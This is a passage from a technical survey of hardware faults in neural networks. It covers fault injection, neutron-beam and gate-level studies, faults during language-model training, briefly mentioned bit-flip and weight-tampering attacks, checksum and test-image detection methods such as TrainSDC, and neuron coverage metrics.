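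Zeroing a weight is also a fairly mild fault. It removes one term from a sum, while a flip in the top exponent bit can make one term larger than all the others combined. Experiments with zeroed weights can therefore show how well a network tolerates missing connections, but not how well it tolerates wildly wrong values. Later researchers tried to find out how faulty hardware changes the values in a network and then to reproduce those changes.

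### Three ways to imitate a hardware fault

The quickest way to simulate a hardware fault is to change some of the network's numbers in software, because the rest of the calculation runs normally. *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that attaches to a network written in PyTorch. The user chooses a layer, a rule for selecting positions in it, and an error, such as a random bit flip or a fixed wrong value. The tool alters the numbers at those positions as the network runs and can compare the results with a fault-free run. But most tools of this kind don't model the chip, so the user has to decide how a fault would change the numbers.

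Simulating the chip removes much of that guesswork. Engineers insert a fault into a model of the chip's gates or registers and run the simulation to see which numbers come out wrong. But hardware-level simulation often takes tens to thousands of times as long as a normal run, and detailed models can take much longer. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) estimated that a full set of injections for one set-up of a simple matrix multiplication would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years.

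The third way to study these faults is to put a real chip in a particle beam. The particles can strike any part of the chip, including parts that software cannot reach, so the experiment gives a realistic rate of wrong outputs, but it does not show where the particle hit or how the error spread. Researchers therefore use beams to check the cheaper methods.

### Single-bit flips against a neutron beam

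Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed GPUs to neutron beams while they ran several image networks, including YOLOv3, which finds and labels objects such as pedestrians in a picture. The beams, in Britain and the United States, were hundreds of millions of times as intense as the natural flow of neutrons at sea level, and the tests corresponded to more than 380,000 years of ordinary operation. The researchers kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs so that two neutrons would rarely disturb the same run, which kept the results comparable with ordinary use.

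A silent corruption counted as critical if it changed what the network detected and tolerable if it changed only the underlying numbers. With memory protection on, 21% of YOLOv3's silent corruptions were critical when it used 16-bit numbers, and 27% when it used 32-bit numbers. For YOLOv1, an older and simpler network, the critical share was 8% without memory protection and 61% with it, because the protection had mostly removed tolerable errors. Tests on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in these networks, may explain this. The error-correcting codes corrected isolated wrong values and wrong rows, but not the rectangular blocks of wrong values that appear when a neutron disrupts the scheduling of many calculations at once.

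The team then tried to reproduce the beam results by altering the outputs of individual instructions on a GPU, using four fault models. The first flipped one bit, and the second replaced a value with a random one. The third and fourth altered a whole warp, a group of 32 calculations that a GPU runs in step. One gave all 32 random values, and the other set them to zero. In matrix multiplication, a single-bit flip always corrupted exactly one element of the result, whereas a neutron usually corrupted several.

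A mixture of the four fault models gave a share of critical errors very close to the one measured under the beam. This share was 8.66 times the share from single-bit flips alone for 32-bit numbers, and 3.53 times for 16-bit numbers. Injecting only single-bit flips would therefore have underestimated the risk of misdetection by these factors.

The match with the beam results may be partly due to chance. The team injected 2,000 faults of each kind into YOLOv3, but nothing suggests that neutrons cause the four kinds in equal numbers. They also injected faults only on video frames in which the beam had caused critical errors. This could raise the share of critical errors for every kind of fault, though it is less likely to explain the large gap between the kinds.

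In chip testing, the stuck-at model can be unrealistic and still useful, because a factory test only has to catch defective chips. An injection experiment, however, estimates how often faults do harm, so its faults need to have realistic effects in realistic proportions, and single-bit flips meet neither requirement.

### Permanent faults in a data-centre GPU

The beam results may not hold for worn or defective chips, because neutrons cause transient faults and the faults in those chips can be permanent. Tung and colleagues, a team mostly from Nvidia, simulated permanent faults in a gate-level model of one of the company's data-centre GPUs, reduced to two of its processor blocks. They ran 63 small programs on it, mainly additions and matrix multiplications in various number formats. In each simulation they inserted one stuck-at fault, then compared the final memory contents with those from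 a fault-free run. The simulations took more than three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, plus another 28,000 in which the hardware raised an alarm or the program hung.

The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values, of which 50.68% were zeros. The paper attributes the zeros to faults in the control circuits, which can prevent a calculation and leave its place in memory empty. Infinities and NaNs made up 1.01%. The remaining 48.31% were ordinary numbers with some of their bits flipped. Fewer than 40% of these had just one flipped bit, whereas a study of ordinary processors at Alibaba had reported that 72 to 98% of flips affected a single bit.

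Wrong values also appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8th or 16th position, because a GPU sends many calculations through the same circuits. A fault in the control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75% of its processor block's output, while a fault in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted much less.

These percentages are shares of wrong values, not of faults. The average silent case contained about 24,000 wrong values, so a few control faults that wiped out large areas of memory weigh heavily in the total. The study also used short test programs, not complete networks, and assumed that every defect acts like a single stuck wire. Still, it gives good reason to doubt the checks for infinities and NaNs that training programs often use, since they would miss almost 99% of the wrong values in this study. Running every calculation twice would catch far more but would double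 the computation.

Zero turned out to be the most common wrong value, so the old experiments with zeroed weights seem a little more realistic. But they removed scattered weights or neurons, while a control fault can erase half of a block's results at once.

### Faults during training

A wrong number during inference affects one answer, unless it is in a stored weight. During training, it can alter the weights, and later steps then build on the altered weights. Each training step has a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass computes the network's outputs and the loss, which measures how far those outputs are from the desired ones. The backward pass works back through the layers to compute the gradients, which determine how each weight will change.

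Tyagi and colleagues studied how a defective GPU affects a whole training run. They simulated stuck-at faults in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU and collected over 6,000 patterns of wrong results. They then trained two small language models from scratch on 16 GPUs, GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million). During training, they used software to insert the patterns that had escaped the chip's own checks. Each run had one faulty GPU, which produced errors in a fixed share of the training steps, from one in a thousand to all of them. They did 7,664 complete runs.

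The researchers judged each finished model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. Fault-free training of GPT-2 Small gave a perplexity of 28.54. They treated any result within 1% of this as unchanged, because fault-free runs vary by up to 1%. GPT-2 Small's results depended on the number format. FP16 is an older 16-bit format with five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and FP8 uses eight bits.

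| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Most runs survived a defective GPU. Faults in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity, but damage appeared when faults occurred in 5% or more. With a fault at every step in FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as without a fault, but one in twenty models had a perplexity of 192.4 or higher.

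*LLM-PRISM* ranks FP8 as the most resilient format because nearly all the FP8 runs that finished were as good as fault-free ones. But FP8 also had the most crashes, so a developer who worries more about crashes than silent damage would rank it last. A crash wastes computing time but is obvious, whereas a silently damaged model may go into use.

In some runs the loss looked normal throughout while the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run. GPT-2 Medium models from these runs had near-normal perplexity but did measurably worse on two language tests. The usual safeguard, skipping a step when the loss becomes infinite or NaN, prevented many crashes but missed some finite errors, and some FP16 models still finished with far worse perplexity.

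Altenbernd and colleagues studied which bits and which stages of training are most sensitive to bit flips. They trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights in bfloat16 on a single GPU, and flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. They ran the detailed tests on the smallest model for 1,000 steps, usually with a fault in one step out of ten. Flips in the top three exponent bits produced NaNs, and flips in the next two raised the loss. Flips in the sign bit, the fraction bits and the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect on the loss.

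In the worked example, only flipping the top exponent bit made the weight enormous, but for numbers of 2 or more, flipping other exponent bits can do the same. The number 2 has the exponent bits 10000000, so flipping the second of them multiplies it by 2^64. This may be why several exponent bits mattered in the experiment.

The effect of a fault also depended on whether it occurred in the forward or backward pass. The researchers targeted one kernel at a time (a kernel is a routine that the GPU runs for a particular job). The small model used five matrix-multiplication kernels in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. Faults in the forward pass sometimes made the loss spike briefly before returning to its previous level. Lasting increases came almost entirely from faults in the backward pass, where the overall size of the gradient sometimes jumped from about 2 to as much as 10^19,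 or to infinity.

Training programs normally guard against large gradients by clipping them. If the gradients' overall size ‖G‖ exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies every gradient by τ/‖G‖. After a jump to 10^19, clipping restores a normal size, but the fault may still have changed the direction of the update. If ‖G‖ is infinite, τ/‖G‖ is 0 and the program discards everything it computed in that step. In a cluster that pools gradients from thousands of GPUs, one faulty GPU could therefore cancel a step's work for all of them. Altenbernd and colleagues raised this risk but did not test it because they used only one GPU.

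The frequency of the faults had a large effect on the loss. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with one in ten steps, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand. Even the lowest of these fault rates is well above anything reported from production. The paper presents the experiments as stress tests and proposes a detector that repeats suspicious steps.

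The two training studies disagree about how much harm faults in the forward pass do. In *LLM-PRISM*, faults in forward outputs were among the most harmful, but in the Berlin experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues they had little effect. The difference may come from the fault models. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one chosen bit in a small part of the GPU, whereas *LLM-PRISM* could corrupt many neighbouring values at once, although it too gives extra weight to single-bit flips, which the gate-level study found to be a minority. *LLM-PRISM* also found that faults in the gradients of the weights largely corrected themselves. One reason is that the training program averages these gradients over all the GPUs, which dilutes one GPU's mistake, and a single-GPU experiment has no such averaging.

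Together, the studies offer an explanation for the tolerance they observed. Exponent bits matter most to training, and Tung and colleagues found that permanent faults flip them less often than fraction bits because the exponent circuits are simpler.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

An attacker can target the bits that do the most damage when flipped. Suppose a network has 100 million weights in bfloat16, or 1.6 billion bits, and flipping any one of 1,600 of them would ruin it. A random flip then has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the network. A tester who injected one random flip per run would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of hitting such a bit, and would probably stop sooner and report that the network tolerates flips very well. An attacker who knows where the 1,600 bits are needs to flip only one. Random injection estimates the average damage over all bits, which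 can be close to zero even when flipping one particular bit would ruin the network.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite security studies in which corrupting a single exponent lowered the accuracy of some networks by 69%. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto presented GPUHammer, an attack that flips bits in the memory of Nvidia GPUs. Tom's Hardware reports that one flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1%. Nvidia urged customers to turn on error-correcting codes, according to The Hacker News (2025). These codes would correct a single flip but might miss three or more.

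An attacker may also want to change particular answers while leaving the rest of the network working. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium showed that an attacker can do this by tampering with a model's weights in a server's memory. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, one altered model assigned a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

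The demonstration ran on Nvidia equipment and required certain conditions, including disabled security settings. Eclypsium considers other makers' hardware open to similar attacks. Nvidia replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. CNN consulted two independent experts, who considered the findings credible.

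The report describes altered weights but does not mention bit flips. The difference matters for defence because an error-correcting code can detect only changes that occur after data was last written. If an attacker overwrites a weight in the normal way, the memory stores a matching code with the new value, so the code does not reveal the change. Detecting it requires comparing the weights with the originals, for example through a checksum kept where the attacker cannot reach it.

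## Detecting faulty hardware with test inputs and checksums

The classical practice applies most directly to testing hardware, because engineers can use a trained network's outputs on a healthy chip as a reference. They can store those outputs, run the same inputs on the suspect chip, and compare the results. The stored outputs don't have to be correct, because a working chip will also reproduce the network's mistakes, such as labeling a husky a wolf.

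### Searching for an input that exposes a stuck neuron

In *Automatic Test Pattern Generation and Compaction for Deep Neural Networks*, Moussa, Hefenbrock and colleagues (2023) adapt the stuck-at model by fixing the output of a whole neuron, instead of a wire, at a value from the range of its activation function, such as 0 or 6 for a function whose outputs lie between 0 and 6. In an image network, they treat a filter, a small set of weights that the network slides across the picture, in the same way. They don't model faults inside a neuron separately, because those faults matter only if they change the neuron's output.

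For each fault, a program searches for the input x that maximises

‖softmax(Net(x)) − softmax(Net_f(x))‖²

Here Net is the healthy network, Net_f is the network with the fault, and softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Unlike training, the search keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. The test detects the fault if the two networks then give different answers.

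The small cat-and-dog network illustrates the goal of the search. Its neuron computes a = max(0, 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.2), and its scores are 1 + a for "cat" and 3 − a for "dog". Suppose the neuron's output can stick at 0 or at 2.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Correct a | Correct answer | Stuck at 0 | Stuck at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | Dog | No change | Cat |
| 2, 1 | 0.2 | Dog | Scores change, still dog | Cat |
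| 4, 1 | 1.2 | Cat | Dog | Scores change, still cat |

A search for a test input that reveals the first fault, starting at (2, 1), would raise x₁, because a larger activation increases the difference between the outputs of the healthy and faulty networks. By the time x₁ reaches 4, the two networks give different answers.

Using a separate test for each fault makes the test set long, so Moussa and colleagues compress it. They check every test against every fault, keep the test that detects the most, remove those faults from the list, and repeat. In their example with six faults, one test detects four and another detects the remaining two, so the other four tests are unnecessary. A second method groups similar test images. Applying both methods made the test sets 6 to 17 times smaller.

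They tried the search on a digit reader with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and on a larger image network. Across six set-ups, the generated inputs changed the network's answer in 88 to 100% of cases, compared with 0 to 66% for random inputs. Adversarial images, which earlier researchers had proposed as tests, changed it in 19 to 88% of cases.

### Test images for a GPU in service

A stuck neuron is a convenient abstraction, but no single component of a GPU corresponds to it. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs*, targeted the multiplier circuits themselves. They wanted a test that could run between ordinary images without loading anything new into the network. A multiplier takes a pixel and a weight in the first layer, and the weights of a deployed network stay fixed, so only the pixels are free. The method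 has three steps:

1. Work out which of the GPU's 128 cores performs which multiplications in the first layer.
2. Give the trained weights to automatic test pattern generation software as fixed values, and let it search for pixel values that expose stuck-at faults in a multiplier.
3. Place those values in an image at positions where each core will multiply them by the intended weights.

Six such images detected an average of 94.74% of the 12,510 stuck-at faults in each multiplier when the GPU ran ResNet-20, an image classifier. Eight images detected 95.46% with DenseNet-121, a larger classifier. The same number of ordinary photographs or random images detected about 85%. Each self-test took around a third of a millisecond, and for ResNet-20 the images and their correct responses filled 467 kilobytes. The fixed weights made about 4% of the faults untestable. The team modelled the scheduling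 of an Nvidia GPU but took the multiplier from a public library of circuit designs, so coverage on Nvidia's own circuit could differ.

Cloud providers use a similar comparison on a larger scale. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that stress-tests its servers and has each run a short language-model training job, then checks the results against stored correct ones. The team obtained 15 servers that had failed these tests. Some had passed at first and started failing only after use. In one experiment, three of the 15 produced no wrong numbers, and on others the errors came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct results. A server that passes once may therefore still be defective, so providers have to keep testing.

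### A changed number or a changed answer

Fault coverage depends on what counts as detection. In the cat-and-dog table, the single input (2, 1) detects both faults if any change in the scores counts, so coverage is 100%. If the answer has to change, the input detects only one fault, and coverage is 50%. Ruospo and colleagues counted any difference in the output of the first layer, so their 95% coverage does not measure how many faults would alter a classification.

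Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *Image Test Libraries for the in-field test of ultra-low-power devices*, compared the network's final answer instead. They used a low-power chip with one multiplier, running a digit-recognition network with 8-bit integer weights. They wrote test patterns into some pixels of a random image and adjusted the other pixels until the network gave each of the ten digits a confidence of about 10%, so that a slight disturbance could change its answer.

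This one image changed the answer for 96.01% of a sample of 551 stuck-at faults. But an ordinary handwritten digit managed 94.93%, and the sample had a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the advantage is uncertain. One reason ordinary images do so well is that two 8-bit numbers can form only 65,536 different pairs, while the first layer alone performs 117,600 multiplications. An image filled with nothing but test patterns did worst, at 90.40%. Its patterns disturbed the first layer, but often too slightly to affect the answer. (The paper also reports that 98.19% of faults pushed the original answer out of the top three. As defined, this figure cannot exceed 96.01%, because an answer that leaves the top three has also lost first place.)

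Detection also depends on which bit is faulty. *AI Eye Charts* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024), a survey of test-image methods, describes one that used the network's answer to judge whether a fault was detected. It detected 90% of faults in the sign and exponent bits of 32-bit numbers, but only 30% of those in the fraction bits.

Some coverage figures give the share of simulated faulty chips that a test detects, rather than the share of faults on a list. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2023) reports 100% coverage from a single test input for chips that store weights as electrical resistances. According to the survey, Ahmed and Tahoori simulated 1,000 chips for each network, with noise or flipped bits in the weights, and counted the share whose output scores shifted by more than a threshold. Noise spread over a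 whole network should be easier to detect than one stuck wire, so their 100% is not meaningfully better than the 95% for GPU multipliers.

Comparing answers requires little memory and no access to the network's layers. The low-power chip had to store one kilobyte for the test image and ten bytes for the correct response. However, a fault that leaves the answer unchanged on the test image may change it on another image. Any changed number is therefore better evidence for deciding whether to replace a chip, while a changed answer is more useful for estimating how much harm a known fault does.

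### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Test inputs cannot catch a transient fault that strikes between tests. For that, the chip has to check its ordinary work while doing it. Most of that work is matrix multiplication, for which Huang and Abraham devised a check in 1984. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

whose product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying this short row by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The column sums of C are also 62 and 72, as they must be, because adding up rows before multiplying gives the same result as adding them up afterwards. If a fault changes 43 to 47, the first column of C adds up to 66, and the mismatch with 62 reveals it.

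Row sums identify the row that contains the error. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93. The faulty product has row sums of 41 and 97, so the error is in the second row, and the column mismatch places it in the first column. Both mismatches equal 4, and subtracting 4 from the faulty entry restores the 43. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes a variant that finds the position from a single row by adding a second sum, in which each entry is multiplied by its position. For the second row, the plain sum is off by 4 and the weighted sum, 1 × 47 + 2 × 50, is also off by 4. Dividing the weighted sum's error by the plain sum's error gives 1, so the first entry is faulty. If the fault had added 4 to the second entry instead, the weighted sum would have been off by 8 and the ratio would have been 2.

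Errors can also cancel. If 43 rises by 4 and 19 falls by 4, the column sums still match, though the row sums don't. If 22 then rises by 4 and 50 falls by 4, all four sums match and every entry is wrong. Random faults are unlikely to cancel this way, but correcting even two errors is difficult. In *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025), checksums corrected all the single errors injected on an Nvidia V100 GPU, with 18 to 29% overhead, but failed to correct the double errors. The paper's own error-correcting code corrected both kinds with up to 37% overhead.

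Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ scalar multiplications, while the extra work for checksums grows only with n². The check therefore adds proportionally the least work on large matrices, such as those that language models use.

### The threshold that rounding forces

The two ways of calculating a checksum agree exactly with whole numbers but usually differ with rounded numbers. Suppose a chip keeps two decimal places, and the checksum covers two entries that should both be 1.004. The chip stores each entry as 1.00, so they add up to 2.00, while the separately calculated checksum of 2.008 is rounded to 2.01. The sums differ even though the chip is working correctly, so the check needs a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.02 prevents this false alarm, but it can also let through a fault that changes an entry by 0.01.

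The classical tolerance is K × u, where K is the number of products summed for each entry and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) explains that this rule holds only if K × u is at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, a typical size in a language model, K × u is about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, which has seven fraction bits, u is about 1/128 and K × u is about 32, so the rule gives no usable tolerance.

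Khosla instead measured the mismatch in each row, relative to the total size of the numbers added, over 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 multiplications on an Nvidia T4 GPU. He then extrapolated to the level that a healthy chip would exceed once in a million multiplications. Using this level as the threshold, he flipped single bits in the finished products, 200 times for each group of bits.

| Flipped bit | Detected |
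|---|---|
| Sign | 78% |
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% |
| Upper four fraction bits | 5% |
| Lower three fraction bits | 0% |

The detector caught 76% of flips in the exponent bits, short of the 90% target he had set before collecting any data. Flipping four low fraction bits instead of one made no difference. His analysis code at first missed some of the worst errors because when a checksum came out infinite or undefined, the comparison with the threshold was false, and the code recorded no fault. The results come from one author and one model of GPU, and the faults were injected bit flips rather than real hardware defects.

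Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues tested checksums on real defects, using their 15 faulty servers and 32-bit arithmetic, where the classical tolerance is valid. The checksums missed the corruption on 14 of the servers. They attribute the misses to errors that were small relative to the whole matrix. Some individual numbers were wrong by a factor of 100 or more, but a number close to zero can be off by that much and still barely change a sum.

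It is less clear whether such small errors matter. Altenbernd and colleagues found that flipped fraction bits had no measurable effect on the training loss. But on the faulty servers, where errors kept recurring, the weights drifted away from those of a healthy run. Checksums are a reasonable first filter for large errors, but passing them is weak evidence that a server is healthy.

### Memory codes, range checks and training signals

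Error-correcting memory detects bit flips in stored data, including those in the low fraction bits that a checksum overlooks, but it does not detect errors in a calculation. If a multiplier produces 47 instead of 43, the memory stores 47 with a matching code and detects no error.

A range check tests only the size of a number. If an activation stays between 0 and 3 throughout a set of fault-free runs, engineers can raise an alarm, or cut the value back to 3, whenever it goes higher. This catches a bit flip that turns a weight of 0.5 into 10^38, but not one that turns it into 0.75. It also misses every number that wrongly becomes 0, which was the most common wrong value in Tung and colleagues' simulated Nvidia GPU.

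During training, engineers can also watch the loss and the gradients. This adds almost no computation because the program calculates both anyway. A large enough fault anywhere in the calculation visibly affects them, but many real faults are too small to notice this way. Ma and colleagues found that hardware errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its size on the worst of their 15 servers, and by less than 2% on 12 of them. The pre-training loss did not show the drift in the weights either. When they adapted trained models to new tasks, the loss did jump on some servers, but in some cases the weights were already ruined by then.

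The detector that Altenbernd and colleagues propose looks for sudden jumps in how far the weights move between steps, and uses jumps in the gradient's size before clipping as supporting evidence. After an alarm, the program repeats the step with the same data and starting weights. A healthy machine should get the same result both times, so a different result means there was a fault, and otherwise the alarm was false.

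### TrainSDC

Using a loss monitor assumes that the faults that disturb the loss most are the most harmful. Xia, Xu and colleagues tested this assumption in *TrainSDC* (August 2026) by injecting faults at different points in two small language models. They compared the loss with that of a fault-free run and recorded the largest rise at any time after the first fault and the rise that remained at the last step. They treated a difference as meaningful only if it exceeded every difference they had seen between fault-free runs.

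The two measurements ranked the faults differently. In a language model, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each word. It compares queries with keys to set how much each word draws on the others, then mixes the values in those shares. Faults in the values, and in the ordinary layers after attention, raised the loss most at first, but the rises faded because the network rescales its numbers at every layer and later steps were correct. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. The softmax in the attention layer turns such an error into numbers of normal size, so range checks and loss monitors tend to miss it, but the wrong shares still affect how the weights change. The pattern held at a lower fault rate and in another layer.

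In the backward pass, the location of the fault mattered much less than the size of the gradients. A small gradient has many zeros among its exponent bits, and flipping one of them to 1 makes the number larger.

TrainSDC protects each of these parts differently:

- It computes the queries and keys twice, reduces each result to a 128-bit fingerprint, and compares the fingerprints.
- For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much the numbers grow or shrink across certain layers. All the GPUs hold the same weights, so one that departs unusually far from the median of the others is suspect.
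- Before the backward pass it multiplies the loss by 2^15, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor, and it divides the gradients by 2^15 before updating the weights.

If either forward check raises an alarm, the program discards the step's gradients and repeats the step. The scaling makes bit flips less harmful but raises no alarm. For example, a gradient of 2^−20 has the exponent bits 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the gradient is 2^−5 and its exponent bits are 01111010, so flipping the same bit divides it by 65,536 instead. Scaling can't help with the top exponent bit, which is 0 for every number smaller than 2.

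The team trained a Llama model with about 1 billion weights and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion on six GPUs. They injected 813 faults per run, each corrupting either 10 or 100,000 numbers. The table shows the added training time and the rise in perplexity over a fault-free run, with Llama first and Qwen second.

| Protection | Added time | 10 wrong numbers | 100,000 wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
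| None | None | 4.04 / 5.43 | Training collapsed |
| Watching for jumps in the loss | About 0 | 4.03 / 5.24 | 27.6 / 36.3 |
| Watching for infinities and NaNs | About 0 | 4.04 / 5.43 | 28.6 / 36.9 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 12.1% / 11.2% | 2.49 / 3.24 | 1.25 / 1.14 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% / 6.76% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.18 |

The two monitors with the lowest overhead were almost useless against the small faults. Altenbernd and colleagues' detector did better when more numbers were wrong, presumably because larger disturbances are easier to detect. ATTNChecker, which applies checksums to attention, increased training time by 7.65% and 36.7% and left perplexity about as high as the loss monitor did.

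With 10 wrong numbers, most of TrainSDC's benefit came from the scaling. Scaling alone limited the rise in perplexity to 0.07 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen, while with the query and key check alone, perplexity rose by 4.00 and 5.22. In a separate test with 48 faults per model, the growth check caught only 35% of these small faults in Llama and 15% in Qwen. With 100,000 wrong numbers, it caught 85% and 67%. Scaling alone ended in infinite gradients with that many wrong numbers, so the method needed all its parts. The growth check raised no false alarms in 200 fault-free steps, but a true false-alarm rate of one in a hundred steps could easily produce that result.

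The experiments covered only transient faults, and the repeated steps were always fault-free. A permanently damaged circuit could make the same mistake in both calculations of the queries and keys, and the fingerprints would then match. Repeating a step on the same damaged GPU would not help either. Since the faulty servers that Ma and colleagues studied had lasting defects, TrainSDC's near-perfect results may not apply to them.

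### Why these checks cannot reveal a learned fault

Each of these methods compares a calculation with what the same network would produce on working hardware, or with the network's usual behaviour, so none of them detects a mistake the network learned in training. The network that learned to tell castles from palaces by the sky calls a sunlit castle a palace even on a working chip, so "palace" is the stored reference answer. The matrix products are correct, so their checksums match, and the activations lie in their normal range because the network has always worked this way. The loss also fell during training, because judging by the sky fitted the labels. If a stuck wire changed the answer to "castle", the self-test would report a fault even though the new answer is correct.

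## Measuring how much of a network the tests exercise

Hardware checks treat the trained network as correct, so they can't detect faults it learned in training. To find those, engineers need to run the network on new inputs and compare its outputs with what it was meant to do. They also have to decide when they have tried enough inputs. Programmers often judge this by statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that their tests run. In 2017 researchers proposed a similar measure for neural networks, and others have since proposed more than a dozen variants.

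### Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, in which neurons take the place of statements. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

The method scales each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1, then searches for inputs that both raise coverage and make several similar networks disagree. The inputs it found had 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

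Neuron coverage records only whether an output was high. *DeepGauge* (2018) proposed k-multisection coverage, which also records where the outputs fall. It takes each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides this range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (sections that at least one test reaches) / (k × number of neurons)

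Take a layer with three neurons, A, B and C, whose outputs ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data. The threshold is 0.5 and k is 4, so the sections meet at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. (The example leaves out the scaling step.)

| Test | A | B | C | Neurons covered so far | Sections covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
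| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Test 2 does not increase neuron coverage, but it moves B's output into a new section. Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold, since the same three tests cover every neuron at 0.25 but only B at 0.75.

Each of these tests alone reaches 3 of the 12 sections, because each neuron's output falls into exactly one section. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost all single tests therefore have the same k-multisection coverage. The criterion can compare sets of tests, but it helps little in choosing which test to run first.

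### Boundaries, sign changes and joint variation

*DeepGauge* also defines boundary coverage, which counts outputs outside the range seen in training:

boundary coverage = (neurons that exceed their training maximum + neurons that fall below their training minimum) / (2 × number of neurons)

One test is enough to cover each. If a fourth test gave C an output of 1.2, boundary coverage would rise from 0 of 6 to 1 of 6. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only outputs above the maximum.

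Another criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, comes from avionics software and requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The fare function's decision has two conditions, "age < 12" and "age > 65". Going from age 8 to age 30 changes only "age < 12", and the outcome changes with it. Going from 30 to 70 does the same for "age > 65". These three tests satisfy the criterion but miss the mistake at age 65.

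*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts this criterion by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. In the sign-sign version, a neuron's sign is whether it is active (above 0) or not. Neuron i and neuron j in the next layer form a covered pair if, between some two tests, i and j both change sign and no other neuron in i's layer does:

sign-sign coverage = (covered pairs) / (all pairs of neurons in adjacent layers)

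The requirement is hard to meet because many neurons usually differ in sign between two inputs. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied the requirement to groups of neurons instead of single ones, and six sets of 800 handwritten digits each still scored 0%.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, gave up counting covered units. Their criterion, NLC (short for "neural coverage"), measures how widely the outputs in a layer vary and how they vary together. It uses the covariance of two neurons, which is the average product of their distances from their own means:

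cov(i, j) = E[(nᵢ − E[nᵢ]) × (nⱼ − E[nⱼ])]

NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

Here nᵢ is the output of neuron i and m is the number of neurons in the layer. For the three tests in the table, the nine absolute covariances add up to 0.14, so NLC is 0.14/9, or about 0.016. NLC has no maximum, so this value is meaningful only when compared with the NLC of another test set on the same network.

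NLC can also fall when a tester adds a test. A fourth test with outputs equal to the current averages (0.3, 0.7 and 0.3) would lower it to about 0.012. Yuan and colleagues prevent this by updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests.

### The argument from code coverage

The case for neuron coverage borrows an argument from programming:

1. Every fault sits in some unit of the system, such as a statement or a neuron.
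2. A unit that no test exercises cannot reveal its fault.
3. Therefore, tests that exercise more units reveal more faults.

Even for programs, the conclusion is only a tendency, since two tests gave the fare function 100% statement coverage and still missed its fault. The argument also works fairly well for a physical fault that disables one neuron, because a tester can reveal an output stuck at 0 only with an input that should make the neuron active.

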